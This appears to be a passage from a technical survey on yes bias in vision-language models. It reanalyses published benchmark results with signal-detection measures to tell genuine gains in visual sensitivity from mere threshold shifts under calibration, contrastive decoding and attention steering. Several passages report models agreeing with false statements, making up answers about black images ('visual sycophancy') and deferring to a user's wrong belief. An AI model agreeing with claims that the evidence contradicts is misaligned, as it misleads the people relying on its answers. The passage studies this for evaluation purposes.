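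A simpler explanation is that the change raises the model's threshold for saying "yes". Half the correct answers on MME are "yes", but the model said "yes" only 42.3% of the time before the change and 29.0% after it. The table gives the sensitivity d′ and criterion *c* implied by the published yes-rates and accuracies, assuming that every reply was "yes" or "no". BEAF tests whether models detect that someone has edited an object out of a photograph, and SugarCrepe pairs an image with two nearly identical captions.

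| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before → after | True share of "yes" | Yes-rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% → 59.6% | 0.22 → 0.26 | −1.30 → −0.27 |
| Winoground | 50% | 95.4% → 75.4% | 0.84 → 0.51 | −1.82 → −0.71 |
| SugarCrepe | 50% | 92.0% → 85.7% | 1.60 → 1.55 | −1.82 → −1.39 |
| NaturalBench | 50% | 85.7% → 66.7% | 1.05 → 0.93 | −1.21 → −0.48 |
| POPE, adversarial | 50% | 57.9% → 45.5% | 1.94 → 2.12 | −0.32 → +0.20 |
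| BEAF | 34.1% | 44.7% → 32.6% | 2.21 → 2.30 | −0.28 → +0.28 |
| POPE, random | 50% | 49.7% → 42.0% | 2.61 → 2.70 | +0.02 → +0.48 |
| MME | 50% | 42.3% → 29.0% | 1.67 → 1.59 | +0.28 → +0.75 |

The criterion rose by 0.4 to 1.1 on every test. Sensitivity (d′) mostly changed little, rising on four tests and falling on four. Its starting values on Winoground and SugarCrepe are rough, because the unmodified model said "yes" to nearly all the true-yes questions in both. A higher criterion helps a model that says "yes" too often and hurts one that already says it too rarely, so it explains the losses on MME and POPE's random split as well as the gains. The model may also have become slightly better at telling whether an object is present, since d′ rose by about 0.1 to 0.2 on those questions.

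The doubling of paired accuracy doesn't contradict this, because paired accuracy can rise a lot just because a model stops repeating one word. After the change, LLaVA-1.5's paired accuracy was still below the 25% expected from random guessing on both HallusionBench and Winoground. Its 53.3% accuracy on HallusionBench was also below the 57.8% that a system would get by always answering "no".

Two side experiments by Chan and colleagues support the same conclusion. If the model has better access to detail, NaturalBench's questions with two options, A and B, should benefit as much as its yes/no questions. But paired accuracy rose only from 39.5% to 41.5% on the A/B questions, compared with 21.6% to 34.6% on the yes/no questions.

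In the other experiment, they showed the model a pizza topped with strawberries and asked whether the scene was normal. The unmodified model said "yes" and then explained that the ingredients weren't typical. In this single example, redistributing the model's attention changed its answer to "no" but left its explanation much the same.

The effect also depends on the model. LLaVA-NeXT-7B showed much the same pattern as LLaVA-1.5-7B, except that its accuracy on MME fell from 75.7% to 40.6%. That is below chance, so some replies were probably no longer "yes" or "no". In the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, redistribution brought no consistent gain and raised the yes-rate on three of five tests. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy changed by less than half a point on all six. Wasted system attention may be part of the problem in the small LLaVA models, but it doesn't seem to be a general cause of yes bias.

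### Right descriptions and wrong answers

The third explanation is that the model errs when it decides on an answer. In *Describe, Don't Decide*, Wu and Latecki (2026) tested eight models with seven to nine billion parameters on 670 GQA questions about whether two things have the same color or material. They asked each model these questions directly. They also had it describe each thing separately ("What is the color of the frisbee?") and applied a fixed rule that labeled the pair "same" if the two descriptions used identical words and "different" otherwise.

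InternVL3, for example, described a frisbee as white and a dress as red, but answered "no" when asked whether the two colors differed. Across the eight models, the models' descriptions gave the right answer for 66.3% of the 1,679 questions that they got wrong when asked directly.

Giving the models a better view of the objects helped little, which suggests that the problem was not simply that they saw them poorly. For 600 of the questions, Wu and Latecki cropped both objects along human-drawn boxes, enlarged them and placed them side by side. Average accuracy rose only 1.1 points, from 68.2% to 69.3%. With the original image, comparing the models' own descriptions raised it from 68.2% to 83.8%. Fan and colleagues found a similarly small gain of 1.3 points on GQA when they steered attention to the right object, though their questions and methods were different.

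The 66.3% is probably somewhat too high, because the rule can reach the right answer from a wrong description. If a model misdescribes one of two objects that differ, as about three quarters of the pairs do, the two words will usually still be unequal and the rule will still give the correct answer, "different". Among the wrong answers that the method corrected, both descriptions matched GQA's annotations in 98.2% of cases where the objects were the same but only 61.3% where they were different. However, some of the mismatches are only differences in word choice. Accuracy also rose on pairs that were the same, from 56.6% to 69.9%, which couldn't have happened if the rule merely answered "different" more often.

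Reminding the model of its descriptions helped less than one would expect. Wu and Latecki put both descriptions into the prompt and asked the original question again. These are the average accuracies for seven models, on questions for which the model had given both descriptions:

| Input for the final decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image and question | 73.2% |
| Image, question and descriptions | 79.9% |
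| Gray image, question and descriptions | 86.3% |
| Question and descriptions, no image | 88.1% |

A gray image of the same size did little harm, so the interference came mainly from what the picture showed. The interference persisted even when the descriptions were accurate. In 571 cases, both descriptions matched the annotations but implied a different answer from the one the model had given directly. The models failed to follow their descriptions in 112 of these cases with the image present and in none without it.

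Wu and Latecki left LLaVA-1.5 out of this comparison because it couldn't reliably compare two words even without an image. Given only its own descriptions, the model scored 45.7%, about the same as when asked directly, while the fixed rule scored 77.2% using the same descriptions. Chan and colleagues did most of their work on LLaVA-1.5, the model this evidence describes least well.

### A preference for "yes" or for "different"

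A model that says "yes" too often may favor the word itself or the conclusion that "yes" expresses in that question. Asking each question in two opposite forms distinguishes the two. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether two colors are the same and when asked whether they are different, it contradicts itself and is favoring the word. If it gives opposite answers to the two forms but is wrong both times, it either misjudged the objects or favors one conclusion about them.

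Wu and Latecki report how often each model contradicted itself and how often it got both forms of a question right. The last column shows the rest, the questions it got wrong in both forms.

| Model | Contradicts itself | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91.6% | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.4% | 46.0% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.0% | 59.9% | 16.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.7% | 63.0% | 13.3% |
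| InternVL3.5-8B | 23.1% | 44.6% | 32.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 22.4% | 61.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.2% | 69.1% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 76.7% | 17.6% |
| Average | 31.4% | 53.0% | 15.6% |

LLaVA-1.5 nearly always gave the same answer, whichever form the question took. The contradiction rate doesn't show whether that answer was "yes" or "no". The repetition may not reflect a bias toward either word, since the models replied with "A" for yes or "B" for no. In six other models, swapping the two options changed 11.8% of the answers.

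Qwen3.5 rarely contradicted itself, but it was right on 97.0% of the pairs that differed and only 25.6% of those that were the same. It leaned heavily toward "different". Four other models leaned mildly toward "different", and three leaned toward "same". A yes-rate could miss this bias. If a test asked "Are these the same?" and "Are these different?" equally often, Qwen3.5 would tend to say "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so its yes-rate would be near 50%.

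Neither kind of preference explains all the errors. If these models had the right information and only leaned too far one way, a better threshold should recover most of the lost accuracy. Wu and Latecki fitted a separate threshold for each model, attribute and form of question on a development set. Accuracy became similar on "same" pairs (67.4%) and "different" pairs (64.1%), but the average of the two rose only from 65.1% to 65.8%. Using the descriptions where available, and the direct answer otherwise, raised the average to 79.8%.

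The direct answers therefore contain less usable information about the objects than the separate descriptions do. A fixed preference for one answer may explain the direction of the errors, but something about comparing two objects in a single step also lowers sensitivity.

It is unclear how far this carries over to questions about whether an object is present. A model can describe a frisbee and a dress separately, but "Is there a couch?" mentions only one object, so there is nothing to compare. Asking for the couch's color would assume that the couch is there.

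### Where the layers change the answer

Looking inside the models gives some support to the idea that the right answer is present before the wrong one comes out. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, gave models an image, a question and a sentence that was false for that image, such as one calling a red car blue. At each layer *l*, they applied the model's final output step to the unfinished computation and compared the probability of the answer that fits the image with that of the answer that fits the sentence:

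$$\text{MDR}^{(l)} = \log \frac{P^{(l)}(w_{\text{vis}})}{P^{(l)}(w_{\text{text}})}$$

A positive value favors the image and a negative value favors the sentence. When LLaVA-1.6-7B gave the wrong answer, the average value was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones. The model's preference shifted toward the sentence in 85% of failures. When the model did not follow the sentence, its preference shifted toward the image or held steady in 89% of cases.

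Li and colleagues tried to exclude simple recognition errors by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five when it was also given an accurate sentence. But that sentence may have revealed the answer, so the filter doesn't guarantee that the model could get the answer from the image. Applying the final output step to intermediate layers also gives results that are hard to interpret, because training fits that step only to the last layer.

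*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) similarly reports that when an image conflicts with a model's expectations, the model captures the visual information clearly even if its answer follows the expectation. Larger models make better use of that information. On questions about color, the visual answer beat the expected one in the final layer 58% of the time in the 8B version of InternVL2 and 87% in the 26B version.

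These results needn't conflict with those of Chan and colleagues, because the two involve different kinds of text. Late layers go wrong when they follow a false sentence, but answers improve when late layers give more attention to text that contains only the question. Attending closely to a question such as "Is there a couch?" needn't make a model answer "yes".

### Agreeing with what the image contradicts

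Statements test agreement more directly than questions because they assert something. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, showed models an image with an absurd statement, such as "The couch is above the teddy bear", and told them to answer TRUE or FALSE. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered TRUE to 78% of the statements and Qwen-VL-chat to 75%. When he reversed the relation in a statement, such as by changing "left" to "right", LLaVA changed its answer only 1.2% of the time and Qwen only 3.1%, so both evidently favored one answer whatever the statement claimed.

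CLIP accepted only 12% of the absurd statements and SigLIP, a similar model, 8%. Thube concludes that instruction tuning teaches models to be agreeable. But he had CLIP and SigLIP choose whichever candidate text fitted the image better, instead of writing TRUE or FALSE, so they could not favor "true". The contrast may therefore come as much from how the models answered as from how they were trained.

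Thube also copied internal values from runs in which LLaVA-1.5 rejected a false statement into runs in which it accepted one. This corrected the answer about 23% of the time, mostly when the values came from attention modules. He attributes the effect to cross-attention layers, but this is doubtful because LLaVA-1.5 has none. It processes image and text tokens together in the same attention layers.

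In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (September 2026), Fang, Chen and colleagues tried to trace such errors through separate steps. They had models fill gaps in captions such as "Some women are playing ... on the beach". In the photograph, the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball. A model that relies on the caption alone is likely to say "volleyball". For each caption, they also asked yes/no questions about the true relation ("Are the women playing soccer?") and the false one ("Are the women playing volleyball?").

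When Gemma 3 4B had kept the wrong word despite the image, it scored 87.5% on questions about true relations but only 16.1% on questions about false ones. When it had used the image to correct its first guess, it scored 94.4% and 59.8%. Three other models also showed this gap. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to rule out misleading details, but a yes bias alone would produce the same gap, because the correct answer was "yes" to every question about a true relation and "no" to every question about a false one. An open question such as "What are the women playing?" would avoid this problem because it can't be answered with "yes" or "no".

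Their data also suggest that errors at the final step are fairly rare in this task. When a model had answered all the yes/no questions correctly, it filled the gap correctly at least 90% of the time, even where the caption strongly suggested another word. Judging by the totals in Wu and Latecki's comparison study, models whose descriptions gave the right answer also gave it when asked directly at most about 75% of the time. Models seem to make more errors at the final step when they have to combine two observations.

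Agreement can also appear when there is no evidence at all. Hong and Quan replaced the images for 1,000 questions with black ones and tested nine models. In 47.8% of cases, the model recognized the problem and declined to answer. In 28.1%, the black image made statements such as "The image is completely black" much more likely and changed the model's output, but the model still gave a made-up answer. They call this visual sycophancy. (An earlier version of the paper put it at 75.9% because it had counted many refusals as made-up answers.)

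The rate varied from 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 71.8% for Pixtral-12B. These models' internal states separated black images from real ones almost perfectly, but that shows only that the models encoded the absence of a picture, not that they also encoded the right answer and didn't output it.

Models that make up answers about black images also don't always lean toward "yes". Pixtral-12B and Molmo2-4B made up answers to 91% and 99% of the questions about black images, and they lean furthest toward "yes" on ordinary POPE questions. But Phi-3.5-Vision made up answers to 77% and leans slightly toward "no" on POPE.

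Nobody in that experiment pressed the model to agree. Studies of sycophancy in the usual sense add a user who holds a wrong belief. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) counts a model's reasoning as sycophantic if, for example, it reaches the right answer and then switches to the user's without citing new visual evidence. *V-FAT* (2026) tests misleading instructions and expectations from training separately, then together. A useful test for yes/no questions would have the user wrongly say "I don't think there's a couch" and then ask "Is there a couch?" Deference to the user would push the answer toward "no", while a yes bias would push it toward "yes".

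### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The three explanations lead to different predictions about sensitivity. If a model gives too little attention to the image, steering attention to the relevant object should raise d′, but steering it to an irrelevant object should not. On VQA-CP, Shrestha and colleagues found that steering attention to irrelevant regions worked just as well as steering it to relevant ones. Fan and colleagues don't report a control with irrelevant regions, so some of their small gain could come from disturbing the model's usual attention.

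If system tokens take up attention needed for detail, redistributing that attention should also raise d′, and it should help with A/B questions as much as with yes/no questions. The published results suggest that redistribution mostly moves the threshold. Wu and Latecki's pairs of opposite questions would test this more directly. If redistribution gives LLaVA-1.5 better access to detail, the model should get both questions in a pair right more often. If it only makes "no" more likely, the model will still give contradictory answers, but by answering "no" to both questions.

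If the error lies in the decision, removing the image after the model has described it should help even when attention stays the same. Wu and Latecki have shown this for comparisons of color and material, but the most important case for yes bias is a false "yes" about an absent object. An evaluator could ask what is in part of the photograph without naming the object, ask whether the object is there, then repeat the second question using only the model's description. If the model describes a corner as empty, says "yes" when asked whether it contains a couch, and says "no" once the image is removed, it had the information it needed but failed to use it when deciding. If it describes a couch in the empty corner, the error came earlier, and changing how it decides would not correct it.

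## Which corrections improve sight and which only move the threshold

A correction can make a model more accurate on yes/no questions by raising its sensitivity (d′) or by moving its criterion (*c*) to a better value, but only a rise in d′ suggests better sight. Moving attention away from the system tokens mostly shifted the threshold by this test. Comparing a model's separate descriptions of two objects did better than the best threshold, and yes/no training with explanations improved both d′ and *c*.

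Moving the threshold alone can raise accuracy on one benchmark and lower it on another. A model with a d′ of 2 and a *c* of 0 is right 84.1% of the time, whatever the share of "yes" answers. A correction that raises *c* to 0.5 lowers *H* from 84% to 69% and *F* from 16% to 7%. Accuracy then rises to 85.1% if 34.1% of the true answers are "yes", as in BEAF, but falls to 78.1% if 62.8% are, as in *BinaryVQA*. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) makes the same point about judging earthquake-style building damage from images, noting that where many buildings should be labelled "Red", giving that label more readily can raise accuracy and F1 even if discrimination gets worse.

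Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, produced such shifts deliberately in text-only models. They asked the models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They steered the models by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations, and trained some models to imitate their own steered copies. This training moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to say "yes" and fell in those that had been too ready to say it. Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion.

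Published accuracies on true-yes and true-no questions are enough to run the test on older corrections. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) tests a correction for questions containing words that match nothing in the image. On Winoground, it raised mPLUG-Owl2's accuracy from 59.6% to 67.3%. Accuracy fell from 92.3% to 55.8% on true-yes questions and rose from 26.9% to 78.9% on true-no questions. These figures imply that the threshold *c* went from −1.02 to +0.33 and sensitivity d′ from 0.81 to 0.95. The percentages fit a test with only 52 questions of each kind, so the rise in d′ could easily be chance. Moving the original model's threshold to *c* = 0, with no change in d′, would have given about 66% accuracy.

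### Contextual calibration

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, proposed a way to find a better threshold without extra labeled data, working with GPT-2 and GPT-3 on text. Their method keeps the prompt and its demonstrations but replaces the new input with something empty, such as "N/A". With one negative and one positive film review as demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, although an empty review gives no reason to prefer either answer.

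Contextual calibration divides each answer's probability by its probability on the empty input, $p_0$, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\tilde{p}(\text{yes}) = \frac{p(\text{yes})/p_0(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})/p_0(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})/p_0(\text{no})}$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for the vegetarian pizza and 0.7 for the empty input. The divisions give 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 for "yes" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333 for "no". Rescaled, "yes" has a probability of 0.39, so the answer changes to "no". (Zhao and colleagues apply a softmax at the end, which gives slightly different probabilities but the same answer.)

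In log-odds, the division subtracts ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, from the score of every question asked with that prompt. This moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 but keeps the questions in the same order, so within one prompt, calibration can't improve how well the model separates the two kinds of question. It can still raise accuracy a lot. For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy, and calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points on their tasks.

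Calibrating each prompt separately could still raise the d′ calculated over several prompts, because it would remove some of the threshold variation caused by uneven mixes of "yes" and "no" demonstrations. This would help few-shot VQA, though the model would process each photograph exactly as before.

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) points out that an empty input can have its own bias. When a task compares two texts and both are "N/A", for example, a model may treat them as a match. The paper's method instead subtracts the average score over a batch of real test inputs. On a balanced test, this puts the threshold at the midpoint, which is the best place for it. But 62.8% of the answers in *BinaryVQA* are "yes", so the method would move a previously unbiased model with a d′ of 2 to a *c* of +0.26 and lower its accuracy from 84% to 82%. A balanced benchmark such as POPE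 would not show this drop.

### A black image is not an empty input

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied contextual calibration to vision-language models. They kept the question and either removed the photograph or replaced it with meaningless placeholder tokens, random noise, or an all-black or all-white picture. Noise and blank pictures didn't improve performance consistently, and their effect depended on the type of question, so they made the two image-free versions, no image and placeholder tokens, their default.

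A likely reason is that a black picture is enough to answer some questions. The correct answer to "Is there a couch?" for such a picture is "no". Suppose a model gives that answer, with a "yes" probability of only 0.02. Calibration then lowers the threshold for that question to 0.02, so the model will answer "yes" for any real photograph with even a faint hint of a couch. The better a model recognizes that a black picture contains no couch, the more this correction pushes it toward "yes" on real photographs.

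Keeping the question also makes the correction different for "Is there a clock?" and "Is the man standing?", which have different expected answers. The correction can therefore reduce language priors that a single threshold would not correct, and d′ over a mixed set of questions may rise. But two photographs paired with the same question get the same correction, so calibration doesn't change which one scores higher.

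### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding also runs the model twice, once normally and once with an input designed to make it hallucinate. It then subtracts the second set of scores from the first. If $z(y \mid v)$ is the model's score for token *y* given image *v*, and *v*′ is the distorted image, the new score is

$$z_{\text{cd}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,z(y \mid v) - \alpha\,z(y \mid v')$$

where α sets the strength of the contrast. The idea is that a model given a poor image relies more on its language priors, so subtracting those scores should leave what it learned from the picture. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative image tokens.

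For a yes/no question, let *m* be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and *m*′ the same difference with the distorted input. The model then answers "yes" when

$$m > \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,m'$$

Contextual calibration uses the rule *m* > *m*′, so contrastive decoding at the usual α of 1 is the same correction at half strength. In the pizza example, contrastive decoding would lower "yes" from 0.6 to 0.49, while contextual calibration would lower it to 0.39. Unlike contextual calibration, VCD distorts the actual photograph, so its threshold varies from one photograph to the next. That variation could raise d′ if it depended on whether the model was hallucinating.

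*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested VCD and SID with LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of POPE questions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracy and yes-rate.

| POPE questions | Method | Accuracy | Yes-rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | None | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.75 | +0.66 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 2.46 | +0.19 |
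| COCO, random | SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 2.55 | +0.43 |
| GQA, adversarial | None | 80.9% | 54.0% | 1.77 | −0.15 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| GQA, adversarial | SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 1.75 | −0.29 |

Both methods made the model say "yes" more often on both sets, which helped where it had leaned toward "no" and hurt where it already leaned toward "yes". Neither method raised sensitivity on either set. With the noisy photographs alone, the model said "yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions, so subtracting those scores pushed its answers toward "yes".

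Two deliberately crude adjustments worked about as well as VCD on the COCO questions. On the random split, VCD scored 88.6%. Adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible scored 87.6%, and changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close scored 89.6%.

### One number for every question

In July 2026, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues made this comparison stricter in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs, then replaced the contrastive term with the same number added to *m* for every question. In the last column of the table, that number is each method's average effect.

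| Method | Accuracy | Yes-rate | d′ | *c* | Accuracy with its average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.49% | 41.2% | 2.31 | +0.43 | – |
| VCD | 85.04% | 48.2% | 2.08 | +0.08 | 86.48% |
| ICD | 85.04% | 40.0% | 2.32 | +0.49 | 84.93% |
| SID | 85.89% | 44.3% | 2.23 | +0.26 | 86.43% |

The best constant, +0.84, reached 86.86%, more than any of the three methods, even though a constant contains no information about any image. VCD moved the threshold almost to the midpoint, which should have helped, but the loss of sensitivity canceled the benefit. Replacing VCD's varying adjustments with their average raised accuracy by 1.4 points, so the variation was reducing accuracy.

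Bendre and colleagues also found that, among questions the model had answered "yes", VCD raised *m* by an average of 3.60 when the object was present and 3.32 when it was absent. It pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further toward "yes". One reason is that the model's internal state still indicated fairly well whether the object was there, even with the noisy image, so the subtraction also removed some of the useful signal.

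The best constant was chosen on the same questions used for scoring, but fitting a single number to 9,000 questions can't inflate the score much. The result also provides a check on the d′ formula. Shifting only the threshold should leave d′ at 2.31, but an accuracy of 86.86% near the midpoint implies about 2.24. Differences of less than 0.1 are therefore too small to interpret.

The pattern extends to newer models. *When Images Speak Louder* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distorts the model's attention to the image instead of the image itself. This method raised POPE accuracy for all four main models tested, but the published recall and accuracy imply that d′ changed by only about 0.05 or less for each. In the same paper, VCD raised Qwen2-VL-7B's POPE accuracy from 87.4% to 88.6% but lowered its HallusionBench accuracy from 68.5% to 65.6%. On POPE, d′ stayed at about 2.6 and *c* fell from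 +0.52 to +0.40. The paper's own method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's HallusionBench accuracy from 65.7% to 70.5%, a much larger gain, but its source is unclear without separate accuracies for true-yes and true-no questions.

### When the baseline picks answers at random

Many of these methods look better than they are because the baseline samples its answers. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and the wrong answer, "yes", 8.8%. Sampling returns "yes" 8.8% of the time, whereas greedy decoding always returns "no". Contrastive methods usually add a cutoff that removes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. In this example the cutoff is 9.12%, which removes "yes".

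On the adversarial GQA questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 75.1% with sampling, 76.4% with VCD, 76.3% with sampling plus the cutoff alone, and 80.9% with greedy decoding. Sampling adds random errors, which lowered d′ here from 1.77 to 1.37. A rise in d′ is therefore good evidence of better sight only if the baseline uses greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues likewise raised an F1 score on POPE from 76 to about 84 just by making the sampling less random, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2.

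*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports significant gains over VCD and regular decoding on POPE, averaged over five runs with sampled output tokens. Averaging makes the comparison steadier, but it doesn't remove the extra errors that sampling adds to the baseline.

### CAST moved both measures

In *CAST*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) started from the observation that models attend more to an image when asked to describe it. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 1,000 questions, each paired with a request for a description, and recorded the output of every attention head, a unit that distributes attention within a layer. They then selected the 100 heads whose outputs best distinguished the two kinds of request. At test time, CAST takes each selected head's average difference between the two, multiplies it by 1.5 and adds it to that head's output. CAST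 adds the same vectors for every question, but their effect on the yes/no scores can vary because later layers combine them with information from the image.

Li and colleagues print the full counts for two POPE splits. For the unmodified model on the popular split, *H* is 1,360/1,500 = 0.907 and *F* is 274/1,500 = 0.183, so

$$d' = 1.32 + 0.91 = 2.23, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.32 - 0.91) = -0.21$$

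With CAST, *H* is 0.851 and *F* is 0.080, which give a d′ of 2.45 and a *c* of +0.18.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | False "yes" | Missed objects | Accuracy | Yes-rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, unmodified | 274 | 140 | 86.2% | 54.5% | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| Popular, CAST | 120 | 223 | 88.6% | 46.6% | 2.45 | +0.18 |
| Random, unmodified | 197 | 160 | 88.1% | 51.2% | 2.36 | −0.06 |
| Random, CAST | 83 | 210 | 90.2% | 45.8% | 2.68 | +0.26 |

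On the popular split, CAST removed 154 false "yes" answers but made the model miss 83 more objects. Li and colleagues present the drop in false "yes" answers as a reduction in yes bias. Much of that drop came from a higher threshold for answering "yes", and the model ended up leaning about as far toward "no" as it had leaned toward "yes". But changing the threshold alone could have raised the original model's accuracy only to about 86.7%, so most of the 2.4-point gain required better sensitivity. Sensitivity (d′) rose by about two and a half standard errors. On the random split, the original model had almost no bias to correct.

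This result is less secure because the paper reports two baselines that lean in opposite directions. In the main results, the unmodified model scores 81.88% on the same popular split, with an F1 of 80.06, which together imply a yes-rate of 41%. CAST gains 6.4 points over this baseline, which leans toward "no", but only 2.4 over the one that leans toward "yes". The main baseline used sampling, which could explain its lower accuracy, but it is less clear why the lean reversed.

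Greedy decoding alone may achieve much of what CAST does. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the unmodified model had a d′ of 2.40 on the popular split and 2.75 on the random split, close to CAST's 2.45 and 2.68. CAST's average accuracy over the three splits is 87.49%, compared with 86.86% for Bendre and colleagues' best constant. These comparisons are rough because the studies may have used different prompts. Li and colleagues also chose CAST's strength and number of heads by their accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions, which may inflate its scores on the other splits. A better test would use greedy decoding throughout and choose the settings on other photographs.

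### What a few-shot study should report

These results suggest some practical rules for anyone who tests how a handful of examples affects yes/no answers:

- Report Yes/No, Number and Other separately for every number of examples, alongside the overall score.
- Print the always-yes baseline for the same questions and scoring code. On VQAv2's Yes/No questions it is about 62, and on POPE it is 50.
- Give the yes-rate next to the true share of "yes", and the number of true-yes and true-no questions answered "yes". Readers can calculate *H*, *F*, d′ and *c* from these. On VQAv2, the validation questions with unanimous yes/no answers would make a clean set.
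- Repeat the test with several draws of examples and several orders, and report the spread. With the same four examples, Zhao and colleagues saw a small GPT-3's accuracy range from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on their order. Three positive examples followed by one negative led it to answer "negative" nearly 90% of the time, so the answer in the last example is worth recording too.
- State the readout, the decoding method and the exact prompt. In text-only tests in *Represented but misread*, telling a version of Gemma 3 4B how common an answer was moved its log-odds by 10.65 with one wording and 5.61 with another.

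A constant-shift control would be a useful addition. The evaluator uses a separate set of questions to find the best constant to add to the yes/no scores of the model without examples, then compares this adjusted model with the few-shot one. If the few-shot model is no better, the examples may have only moved the threshold on yes/no questions. This control requires the model's token probabilities. If a model returns only text, the evaluator can still compare *H* and *F* with and without examples.
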